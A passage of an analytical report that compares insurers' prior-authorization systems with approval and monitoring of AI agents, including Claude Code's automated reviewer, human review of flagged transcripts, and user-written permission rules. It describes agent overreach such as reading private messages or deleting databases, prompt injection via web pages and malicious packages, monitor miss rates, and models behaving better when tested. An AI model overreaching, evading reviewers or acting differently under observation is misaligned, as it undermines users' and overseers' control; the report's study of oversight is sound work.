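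The five-request minimum could be hard to meet because the requests had to be for the same service, to the same insurer, within six months, and insurers required authorization for about 3,000 services. A surgeon who made 30 requests might have spread them over ten procedures and four insurers. Requests for patients in plans outside the law didn't count, which confused many clinicians who thought they had qualified. The Texas Medical Association's *2025 Legislative Wrap-Up* (2025) also blames insurers for applying the law inconsistently.

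The Texas Legislature amended the law in 2025. Since September of that year, insurers have had to look at a full year of requests and count those from all the plans that they and their affiliates run, including plans the law does not cover. This addresses the main obstacle, though the clinician must still have provided the service at least five times. Insurers must also report each year how many exemptions they grant, refuse and withdraw. The Texas Department of Insurance has proposed rules for these reports, which should eventually show how much difference the amendment has made.

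Five requests are also too few to judge a clinician by. A clinician with five requests reaches 90% only if the insurer approves all of them, because four out of five is 80%. The table shows how often clinicians would reach 90% if each of their requests had the same independent chance of approval.

| Chance that the insurer approves each request | Chance of reaching 90% with 5 requests | Chance of reaching 90% with 20 requests |
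| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 77% | 92% |
| 85% | 44% | 40% |
| 70% | 17% | 4% |

Insurers in the Texas survey had approved 85% of requests on average before the law, so a clinician with that approval rate and five requests would have had a 44% chance of qualifying for an exemption. Requiring 20 requests would identify the best and worst records more reliably, but it would also exclude even more clinicians. Decisions to withdraw an exemption also rely on small samples, since the insurer may check as few as five claims.

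### Insurers' own gold cards

Some insurers run gold card programmes voluntarily. UnitedHealthcare launched a national one in 2024. A group of clinicians qualifies if the insurer approved at least 92% of its eligible requests, after appeals, in each of the past two years. The group needs only 10 eligible requests a year, which can be for different services and from different clinicians. This makes it easier to qualify than in Texas, but it also means a good record on one procedure can earn an exemption for another.

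UnitedHealthcare says the number of groups that qualify for its gold card programme has risen by 80% since the programme began, but this doesn't show what share of groups qualify. *Reducing Scope of Claims Subject to Prior Authorization* (2026), a progress report from the insurers' association AHIP, says the programme has reduced requests from eligible groups by an average of 30%. On average, then, practices with a gold card still make most of their usual requests. According to *UnitedHealthcare grows gold card program*, from Becker's, the insurer checks every year whether groups still qualify, and can remove them over patient safety problems or slow replies to its questions.

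Other insurers have similar programmes. Centene announced one in October 2026 for more than 160,000 providers, initially for some outpatient services (LaPointe, 2026, *Centene joins insurers waiving prior authorizations for top providers*). Highmark, a Blue Cross Blue Shield insurer, has exempted 25,000 clinicians for at least one type of service and handles 40,000 of their cases a month this way, or fewer than two per clinician. Physicians in the AMA's survey reported about 40 authorization requests a week across all insurers, so a gold card from a single insurer probably removes only a small part of the burden.

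Exempt clinicians might start ordering care that patients don't need. AHIP reports that low-value imaging requests instead fell by 9% in a programme at Independence Blue Cross. This is weak evidence, because AHIP represents insurers and gives no comparison group.

Centene, Highmark and UnitedHealthcare still require exempt clinicians to notify them before treatment. The clinicians don't have to wait for an answer, but the insurers can see how they use the exemption. An organization that exempts an agent from approval should likewise keep a record of the agent's actions.

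### Can an agent earn a gold card?

The Singapore Consensus recommends a similar approach for AI agents, called graduated autonomy. The document came out of a meeting Singapore organized in May 2026 and has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. In its companion report on agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) argue that agents now take too many steps for people to approve each one, so people should instead make decisions at set points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive the actions are. They write that autonomy should be "earned rather than granted by default", and that the organization can relax these requirements as an agent proves reliable.

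Exempting trusted agents and routine actions from approval can reduce reviewer fatigue while still giving untested agents less freedom than proven ones. People can still monitor an agent when fewer of its actions need approval. Bengio and colleagues cite research by Anthropic in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often.

However, the principle doesn't specify how much good behaviour is enough or how to measure it. Clinicians earn gold cards through their approval rates, which would be a very poor measure for an agent. Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts according to a figure cited by Salerno and colleagues, and 97% according to Anthropic's August 2026 announcement. Either way, the average agent would pass UnitedHealthcare's 92% test. Suppose a tenth of an agent's requests are dangerous, and its users refuse 13.6%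 of those, as Anthropic's testers did, and 3% of the rest. They would still approve about 96% of its requests, easily enough for a gold card.

Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since they may only reflect fatigue. A clinician's approval record is better evidence because the insurer had some reason to refuse. An agent's record should consist of actions that somebody has properly checked, for instance by having experts re-examine a random sample.

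The record also has to be long if the organization wants to rule out rare disasters. If experts check 100 actions and find nothing dangerous, up to about 3% of the agent's actions could still be dangerous (at 95% confidence). To lower that limit to 0.1%, they would have to check about 3,000 actions and find nothing dangerous.

By then, the agent may have changed. A Texas exemption belongs to one identified clinician, who will probably practise next year much as they did this year. A developer can replace an agent's underlying model without changing the agent's name. Some agents also change as they learn from their work. Bengio and colleagues call these agents a "moving target" and cite research in which particular experiences made such agents less safe.

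An exemption should therefore apply to one version of an agent, with particular tools and instructions, and lapse if any of these change. But if updates arrive every two months and a good record takes six months to build, no version will qualify. The organization could instead run each new version on tasks from the old version's record and compare the results. This is much quicker, but less reliable if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves better because of it.

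Delegation causes a similar problem. In Texas, nurses and physician assistants can rely on the exemption of the physician who supervises them. An exempt agent may also hand part of a job to other agents, but these could run on a cheaper model whose record nobody has checked.

The Texas rule that a record counts only for a particular service makes more sense for agents than for clinicians. An agent that has run a project's tests safely a thousand times hasn't shown it can be trusted to tidy a shared repository. Narrow categories excluded most clinicians because they made too few requests in each one, whereas an agent can make hundreds of requests a day, but most will be routine. The agent may run the tests a thousand times before it deletes one remote branch, so it builds a record fastest for the actions that least need review.

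Organizations that exempt an agent could copy Texas's random checks but have little reason to copy the state's limits on withdrawing exemptions. Under the amended law, an insurer can withdraw an exemption only in January and must give 25 days' notice. These limits protect clinicians from insurers that might gain by withdrawing exemptions unfairly. An agent doesn't need that protection, so an operations team can put it back under review as soon as a check finds a problem.

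### Dropping approval for a whole service

Insurers can also stop requiring authorization for a service, which helps even clinicians with no track record. In June 2025, dozens of insurers signed a voluntary pledge, announced by the Trump administration, that included requiring authorization for fewer services. AHIP says these reductions will mean 6.5 million fewer authorizations in 2026, a drop of 11% overall and more than 15% in Medicare Advantage.

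These numbers are projections. Each insurer listed the billing codes it had removed by January 2026 and counted how many of its 2024 requests had involved them. The calculation misses any change in how often clinicians request the remaining services, and AHIP doesn't mention subtracting codes that insurers added. The calculation also can't cover all of the 52.8 million Medicare Advantage decisions KFF counted, because a 15% cut to those would be 7.9 million, more than AHIP's total for all the markets it includes.

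Still, some of the cuts are substantial. Cigna stopped requiring authorization for 345 tests, procedures and services. It estimates that this would have avoided 521,000 authorizations in 2024, or about 15% of its medical total. UnitedHealthcare promised in May 2026 to drop 30% of its remaining authorizations by the end of the year, including those for heart ultrasounds and some outpatient surgery.

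*Insurers Hedge on Trump-Backed Pledge To Improve Denials Process* (Sausser and Rayasam, 2026) reports that patients and clinicians say they have noticed little improvement. Some insurers now say they won't carry out every part of the pledge. Greg Murphy, a physician and member of Congress who took part in the launch, says it has "no teeth".

Even if the cuts to prior authorization are real, they may do little for the patients with the most to complain about. Insurers start with services they nearly always approve. This saves clinicians' time and shortens some waits, but the patient with the broken hip still needs approval for her nursing facility, as do patients who need even more expensive care that insurers often deny.

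Dropping a requirement also removes any deterrent effect it had, so insurers should check whether use of the service rises afterwards and whether the extra care is useful. This matters less for agents, which have little reason to avoid making requests.

### Letting users write the rules

An agent's user can set standing rules that decide in advance whether to allow a type of action, refuse it or ask each time. Some users write very broad rules to escape the prompts, but a careful set of rules might protect them better than a long series of quick decisions. Yan tested this in August 2026, in the study where 113 people supervised an agent through a simulated day.

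One group approved or refused all 18 actions by hand. In the second group, an AI model screened the actions first, let 8 through and passed the other 10 to the user. The third group set four standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Five harmless actions, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

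Seven of the 18 actions were overreach, such as reading the user's private messages.

| | Approved each action | Model screened first | Wrote standing rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds, including writing the rules |

The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the people who approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the model, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

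The rules didn't make up for this by letting more useful work through. The "never" rules alone blocked 11 of the 385 actions that the task required, so the group with the rules scored at most 37 out of 100. The group that approved each action scored about 54, and the group with the model about 51.

People manually approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that ran in this group, so careless "allow" rules were not the main cause. Of the 140 rules people wrote, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and only 10 were "allow". Most of the overreach therefore came back to the user as a prompt, and the user usually approved it.

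People who had written rules also approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that saw every action and 46% in the group with the model. Part of this gap arose because ten people had chosen "never" for private information, so the agent never asked them about private messages, and the people it did ask were probably more relaxed about privacy. But this can't explain why the rule-writing group blocked less overreach in total, because that total includes everything the "never" rules stopped.

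Perhaps people felt the rules had already dealt with the danger. The study can't establish this, since the three designs differed in several ways and Yan didn't ask people why they approved each action.

The sample was small, and 19 of the 35 people who wrote rules were not randomly assigned, because they joined later, when Yan was recruiting only for that group. The result was similar without them. The other 16 blocked 25 points less overreach than the people who approved each action (95% confidence interval 9.8 to 40.2).

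A bigger limitation is that the task was short and scripted, with no real money or messages at stake, and contained far more overreach than an ordinary day would. In longer use, rules should save more time, because people write them once and avoid prompts every day. But weeks of prompts under "ask" rules could make people less careful.

### Stating a preference or committing to a rule

Yan explains the result as a gap between a preference and a commitment. Someone who says they don't want an assistant to read their messages has stated a preference. They commit to it only by choosing "never", which also rules out exceptions they might later want. If they choose "ask", they have to decide again when the agent requests access, perhaps while they are busy and the request sounds helpful.

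Before the task, everyone answered two example questions about each category. In 22 cases, someone who later wrote rules had answered "allow" to both examples or "never" to both, but they wrote the matching rule in only 11 of these cases. During the task, people in this group received 56 prompts for overreaching actions that they had earlier said the agent should never take, and they approved 24.

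Choosing "ask" was often reasonable, though. In 66 of the 140 cases, people gave different answers to the two examples, so neither "allow" nor "never" would have suited both. In the spending category, for example, "never" would have blocked a $35 airport ride that the task required, while "allow" would have let the agent buy a $25 lounge pass that it didn't.

The private information category was different, because both actions in it were overreach. If everyone had chosen "never" there and made the same decisions elsewhere, the group would have blocked 54% of the overreach instead of 40%, with no loss of useful work. Only 10 of the 35 chose "never", while 23 chose "ask". They didn't know which requests were coming, though, and many people can imagine wanting an assistant to look something up in their messages.

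People in all three groups reported feeling highly in control. A company therefore can't tell from users' satisfaction whether their rules protect them.

Narrower rules would be easier to commit to. A user who won't allow all spending might allow rides under $40. Yan suggests that the agent's software could propose such rules. After the user approves several messages to the same colleague, it might offer to allow messages to that colleague while still asking about anyone new.

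This could work well, but it runs into the problem that Salerno and colleagues describe. If users approve overreach out of habit, the software will learn from those approvals and may propose a rule that allows more of it, which users might also accept out of habit. It would be safer to propose "allow" rules only for actions that are easy to undo, and to show users a few examples of what each rule would let through.

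An action can also belong to more than one type. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 98.1% of software practitioners were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions, but 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. Reading someone's bank transactions is read-only, but it also exposes sensitive data. A rule that protects private information should therefore override one that allows reading, and in Yan's design the strictest matching rule always applies.

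Even a firm rule works only if the software recognizes which actions it covers. Yan built a program that uses an AI model to sort agents' tools into categories from their descriptions, and simulated a "never" rule for each category. The rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have blocked and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. When the program referred doubtful cases to the user, the share that could get past a rule without review fell to 11%, but unnecessary interruptions rose to 7%.

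The test deliberately included ambiguous tools, so the error rates may be lower in ordinary use. The 113 participants didn't encounter these errors, because Yan had checked the category of every action beforehand. A user outside the study who chose "never" could get less protection than they expected.

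## Handing the review to software

Software handles more of the review in some approval systems than in others. At Magellan Healthcare, an algorithm can approve a request immediately but leaves every other decision to people. Claude Code's automated reviewer can also refuse, so many requests never reach a person. In other systems, a program recommends an answer and a person signs it.

Software that can only approve requests may approve bad ones, but it can't refuse good ones. Software that can also refuse requests on its own may make both mistakes. If a person has to sign every refusal, they can catch good requests the software would have refused, but they never see the bad ones it approved.

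UnitedHealth and Cigna both say that doctors make their denials. Patients have sued both companies, arguing that software really made them.

### The dispute over nH Predict

After the patient with the broken hip reaches her nursing facility, the insurer reviews her case again from time to time and stops paying if it decides she no longer needs to be there. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth does these reviews with the help of a program called nH Predict, which forecasts the length of a patient's stay by comparing her with about six million earlier patients.

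The lawsuit over nH Predict began in November 2023. Potter (2026) describes the lead case in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*. Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The plaintiffs say nH Predict ended coverage for patients like him, although their plans promised that medical staff would decide.

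The widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate" also comes from the lawsuit, but the figure is an overturn rate. The plaintiffs allege that patients won about 90% of their appeals but appealed only about 0.2% of denials, so the figure is very weak evidence of how many of the other 99.8% were wrong.

Potter alleges that internal documents set naviHealth's staff a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the program's forecast, and that employees who missed it risked discipline. If the target applied to each patient, it left almost no room for judgement, since 1% of a 20-day forecast is about five hours. Staff could still have made exceptions if it applied to the average over many patients.

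UnitedHealth gives a different account in *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). It says that nH Predict helps staff plan a patient's discharge, for example by arranging home care in time, and that naviHealth never uses it to deny care. Care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, may approve a stay but not refuse it. If they can't approve it, one of about 122 doctors reviews the patient's records and applies Medicare's criteria without relying on the forecast. UnitedHealth also says coordinators stopped using nH Predict for prior authorization in May 2023.

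Even if all of this is accurate and the doctor decides every case independently, the program could still affect who loses coverage by influencing which cases reach the doctor and when. UnitedHealth Group says that coordinators use the forecast to help set the date of the next review. If the program forecasts 17 days for the hip patient, a coordinator may check on her around then and send her case to a doctor if it looks doubtful. If the forecast is 25 days, the doctor might not see her file until about a week later.

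In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but he let the patients argue that UnitedHealth broke its contract. A magistrate judge then ordered the company to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). She also cited a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay had more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. But UnitedHealth began using naviHealth's staff and software at the same time, so the increase doesn't show whether the staff or the software was responsible.

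No court has yet decided whether the software made the denials. The *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the patients until December 31, 2026 to ask to represent everyone in the same position, and set a target trial date of around December 2027. Those dates may have changed, because in September the court let UnitedHealth amend its defence and told both sides to propose new deadlines, according to the *Scheduling Order* (2026).

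### A pilot that pays contractors from the savings

Traditional Medicare began testing its own automated review in January 2026. The pilot, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), covers Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It applies to services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections for back pain and skin substitutes for chronic wounds. Axios' *Medicare's prior authorization has doctors on edge* (2025) also lists deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease and a type of knee surgery for arthritis. Clinicians can skip the prior authorization request, but a contractor will check the claim later.

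CMS hired six technology companies, one for each of six states. Their AI makes the initial decision, and a licensed clinician has to sign before the company can deny a request, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*.

The companies in the WISeR pilot earn a percentage of what Medicare saves. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* contrasts this with Medicare's regular contractors, which are reimbursed for the cost of their reviews whatever they decide. A WISeR contractor loses its payment for a case if the patient wins an appeal. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports that CMS thinks this arrangement rewards companies for getting decisions right the first time. CMS also says it will monitor denials and can cut a company's payments or remove it from the pilot.

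The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that sued for the pilot's records, disagrees. The records released to EFF show that a poor quality score reduces a company's payments by only 5 to 10%. A capped penalty like this can make a small number of wrongful denials unprofitable but leave a larger number profitable. Suppose a company makes 1,000 justified denials and earns the same amount for each denial that stands. If it adds 100 wrongful denials and patients successfully appeal 12 of them, it gets paid for 1,088. A 10% penalty reduces that to the equivalent of 979, so the wrongful denials lose money. If it instead adds 200 and loses 24 on appeal, the same penalty leaves it with the equivalent of 1,058, so it comes out ahead.

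The pilot started badly. In February, CMS told the New Jersey contractor that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days, when the limit was three. The Arizona contractor had sent no letters at all. Both contractors blamed the rushed launch and said they had since fixed most of the problems. In Ohio, the contractor Innovaccer warned CMS a month before the launch that its software wasn't ready and that it would approve every request in the meantime. That would have meant no improper requests were caught, but clinicians in Ohio were soon complaining of waits of several weeks.

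Hospitals in Washington reported similar delays. In a survey of 16 of them, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that patients used to get within about two weeks. One hospital system's wait for urgent approvals rose from 1 day to 15 to 20 days, according to a report from the office of Senator Cantwell, a critic of the pilot.

Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) describes a study that compared the six pilot states with the rest of the country through June. Patients there received 15% fewer steroid injections for back pain than expected, and nearly 20% fewer of the other services combined. The researchers can't yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary.

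The gap was largest in the first three months and then narrowed, possibly because clinicians learned how to get requests approved. Some patients may also have received treatment in May that they should have had in March, which would produce the same pattern. If so, part of the early drop was care that was delayed rather than never received.

The Senate voted in July against taking up a proposal to repeal the pilot, but a House committee had already approved a ban on funding it. Congress will have another chance to stop the pilot when the current spending law runs out on December 11, 2026.

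### Does a required signature secure judgement?

WISeR's requirement for a clinician's signature is similar to existing legal requirements. Federal rules require a suitably qualified professional to review a Medicare Advantage plan's medical denials. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since 2025, bars software from denying care as medically unnecessary and requires a physician or another qualified professional to decide.

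These laws settle who is responsible for a denial, but they can't guarantee that the person thinks about it. Suppose a program recommends refusing 100 requests and is wrong about 30. One clinician reads the files and corrects 25 of the 30 errors before signing. Another signs all 100 refusals, which supplies the same signature but corrects none of the errors. By their former colleagues' account, Cigna's doctors acted like the second clinician when they signed batches of PxDx denials.

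Early figures from Texas suggest that WISeR's reviewers there do more than sign off on whatever the first stage proposes. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* cites a Washington Post report that about 62% of requests were approved initially, and 84% after a physician had reviewed the others. So physicians approved 22 of every 38 requests that reached them, or 58%, even though each approval cost their employer a possible payment. Some of those requests may have succeeded because new records arrived, and the figures don't show whether the physicians approved the right ones.

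A low rate of disagreement would be as ambiguous as a high approval rate. To interpret it, regulators could plant some wrong recommendations or have clinicians decide some cases before seeing the recommendation, but a law that requires only a signature does not produce either kind of evidence.

The rule is also one-sided, because it applies to denials but not to automatic approvals. A clinician who sees only proposed denials can lower the false refusal rate but cannot raise the catch rate. Similarly, an operations team that reviews only the actions the software proposes to block will not see a database deletion that the software approved. The rule makes sense in medicine, where wrongful denials are the main worry, but it would be a poor one to copy for AI agents, where wrongful approvals usually do more harm.

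### How Claude Code's reviewer decides

Claude Code's auto mode uses software for most of the approval decision. Anthropic describes three levels of checking.

1. **Actions that can't change anything go straight through.** The agent can read files and search the code without review. The user's own narrow rules, such as one that allows a code formatter, also still apply.
2. **Edits inside the project folder also skip the reviewer.** The user can inspect and reverse these changes later with the project's version control.
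3. **Nearly everything else goes to an AI model.** This includes shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

At the third level, the model first makes a quick decision to approve or flag each action, without reasoning and under an instruction to lean towards blocking. Approved actions run. If the model flags an action, it reviews the same information again, reasoning step by step before deciding. Most actions pass the first check, so the second, which is slower and uses more compute, runs only on the rest.

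The model applies more than twenty default rules about what to block, such as destroying data, weakening security and sending information outside. It then considers exceptions and whether the user authorized the action. It is instructed to treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorized. For example, "can we fix this?" counts as a question, not as permission. A company can add its own rules and list the servers it trusts.

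The model also checks what a command would do, not just its wording. When the agent runs a script it wrote, the model evaluates the script's contents. This should catch a deletion inside a harmless-looking test script, which a user reading the prompt could easily miss. It helps less with code the agent didn't write. Willison imagines a malicious package whose instructions include running a certain download command before testing. The command looks like an ordinary part of the job, and he doubts that any version of auto mode could catch it.

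An agent can also hand part of a job to a second agent. The first agent's instruction looks to the second like a request from the user, so everything in it seems authorized. The reviewer therefore checks the instruction before the handover, while it can still compare the instruction with what the user wrote. It also checks the second agent's actions at the end, in case hostile text in a file or web page has misled that agent.

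### What the first version missed

Anthropic tested the first version in early 2026 on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents, 52 real cases of overreach, and 1,000 invented attempts to leak data.

| | Ordinary actions refused | Real overreach missed | Invented leaks missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Fast filter and slower check | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

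The slower check makes the reviewer much less annoying but somewhat less safe. By the score used earlier (catch rate minus false refusal rate), the fast filter alone does slightly better, at 85 against 83. But overreach is rare in ordinary use, so wrong refusals add up quickly. Given 10,000 acceptable actions and 10 cases of overreach, the filter alone would wrongly refuse 850 actions and stop about 9 cases of overreach. Adding the slower check would cut the wrong refusals to 40 and still stop about 8. Most developers would surely accept that trade, and those faced with 850 wrong refusals might turn the reviewer off.

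The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it represents about 9 misses out of 52 cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The 52 cases also came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. The test therefore excluded overreach that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for software to detect.

Since then, Anthropic has strengthened the reviewer with help from Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety problems. Apollo inserted invented attacks into real coding sessions. After Anthropic gave the reviewer more information about the project, such as whether a repository was public, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. The reviewer also improved on attacks that Anthropic had never seen, so it hadn't just learned the examples. The 7% covers deliberately malicious actions, so it doesn't replace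 the earlier 17% for overreach.

Anthropic also cites the experience of a customer, the software company Gusto, where about 10% of sessions since mid-May have included at least one refusal. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the reviewer is useful. That may be right, but false alarms alone could produce the same figure. If a session has 26 acceptable actions and the reviewer wrongly refuses 0.4% of such actions, the chance of at least one wrong refusal is about 10%.

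### Did automated review prevent more harm?

Anthropic also looked for harm in real use. Its safety system had flagged some Claude Code sessions in May and June 2026, and another AI model graded each one on how much harm the agent did and how clearly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live company database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

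This is better than a laboratory test in one respect, because the work and the damage were real. But the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not all sessions. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, of which 63 involve serious harm. If the safety system flags all 63 in each mode, but flags 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 automated ones in total, the shares will be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the modes are equally dangerous. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions of each kind it flagged.

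The users also weren't randomly assigned. People who approved actions by hand may have done so because they were working on something delicate, where a mistake does more harm. The bias could also work in the opposite direction, because auto mode suits long jobs, which give an agent more chances to do damage. In that case, the true benefit could be larger than it looks. All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to share data, which may exclude many companies with sensitive systems.

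In a manual session, the user may have approved a harmful action at a prompt without having asked for it beforehand, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the grader counted that approval as an explicit request. If the grader was built on a similar model to the reviewer, it might also have overlooked the same harmful actions, which would make auto mode look safer than it was.

So the comparison is consistent with auto mode preventing a good deal of harm, but it can't show how much. Randomly assigning teams to the two modes would help here too, provided someone investigated every serious incident, including those the safety system didn't flag.

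Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans in August 2026. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps on those plans. Enterprise administrators were to receive an email before the change reached them.

OpenAI's equivalent for Codex, called Auto-review, is still optional. Anthropic paid an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test both products against hostile instructions hidden in web pages and other content. None of 720 attacks succeeded against any of three Claude models with auto mode on, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review.

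These results reflect the underlying models more than the reviewers. Without a reviewer, attacks on Claude succeeded only 0.09% of the time, so auto mode had almost nothing to prevent. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time without a reviewer, and Auto-review stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The test excluded the safeguards in each company's own browser tools, and OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

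### Fifty transcripts a week

The companies that build these systems rely heavily on software to review their own agents. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, estimate from company reports that people on dedicated safety reviews see less than 0.01% of what agents do inside Anthropic and OpenAI. The estimate mostly covers review after the fact and excludes engineers who read an agent's code or answer its questions in the course of their work.

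According to Anthropic's figures, automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand. Other software filters and summarizes these, and people then read about 50, which is one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts and at most about one in a million of all transcripts.

Reading so few may be reasonable, since most transcripts are probably harmless and reading a random sample would waste people's time. But it depends on the software choosing the right 50. If one transcript in a million contained a serious problem, there would be 50 to 100 of them a week, which would take up all of the reviewers' time or more even if the software chose perfectly.

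An emergency would make this worse. Pistillo and colleagues consider an incident that produces 5,000 flags. Reading them at 50 a week would take almost two years. The company could move more people to the job, but they would have to learn it during the emergency. Even a prompt response can leave an agent a lot of time to act. In one OpenAI incident, a monitor flagged the agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began looking three minutes later, but stopping the run took another two and a half hours.

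Apollo, where the paper's authors work, has tested the automated reviewers at both companies by planting flaws in agents' work. Neither company has published a similar test of the people who review the work after the software does. The paper recommends planting flaws across all agent activity and counting how many get past both the software and the people. Airport security does something similar by projecting fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays.

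This test would be especially useful because the software and the agents may share weaknesses. If one company's models do the work, flag problems and summarize them for the reviewer, a flaw they share could stay hidden at every stage. Planting a flaw of that kind would reveal the shared weakness.

### Careful people and hurried people

Anthropic says its software reviewer shouldn't replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and in August it still advised users to check important changes to live systems themselves. But it also promotes auto mode with the finding that the software caught 89% of dangerous commands, while people caught 13.6%.

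These two positions are compatible because they concern different people. The advice assumes a reviewer who knows the system and reads each command carefully. The test measured paid testers answering prompts one after another on a project that wasn't theirs. A company deciding whether to keep people in the process should ask which group its own reviewers resemble. A developer on the fiftieth prompt of the afternoon is probably more like the paid testers, while an engineer who sees three proposed database changes a week could be much closer to the careful reviewer.

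However, the advice assumes that careful people do better than the software, which nobody seems to have tested. Under favourable conditions, the volunteers who saw a clear statement of consequences refused 76% of harmful requests. The first version of Anthropic's software caught 83% of real overreach. The tests used different requests, so they don't show which is better, but they give no reason to assume that careful people do better.

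A person can still be useful without outperforming the software, as long as they catch some of what it misses. If software misses 17 of 100 dangerous actions and a person catches half of those, 8 or 9 get through. Anthropic's testers would have added almost nothing this way. To do better, a careful person would have to see the high-stakes actions that the software approved, not only the ones it blocked.

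The software's known mistakes suggest that a person could help most by clarifying consent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the software misjudged the user's consent rather than the danger. Anthropic tried changing the reviewer's instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits. When an action is dangerous and permission for it is only implied, the software could instead ask the user what they meant.
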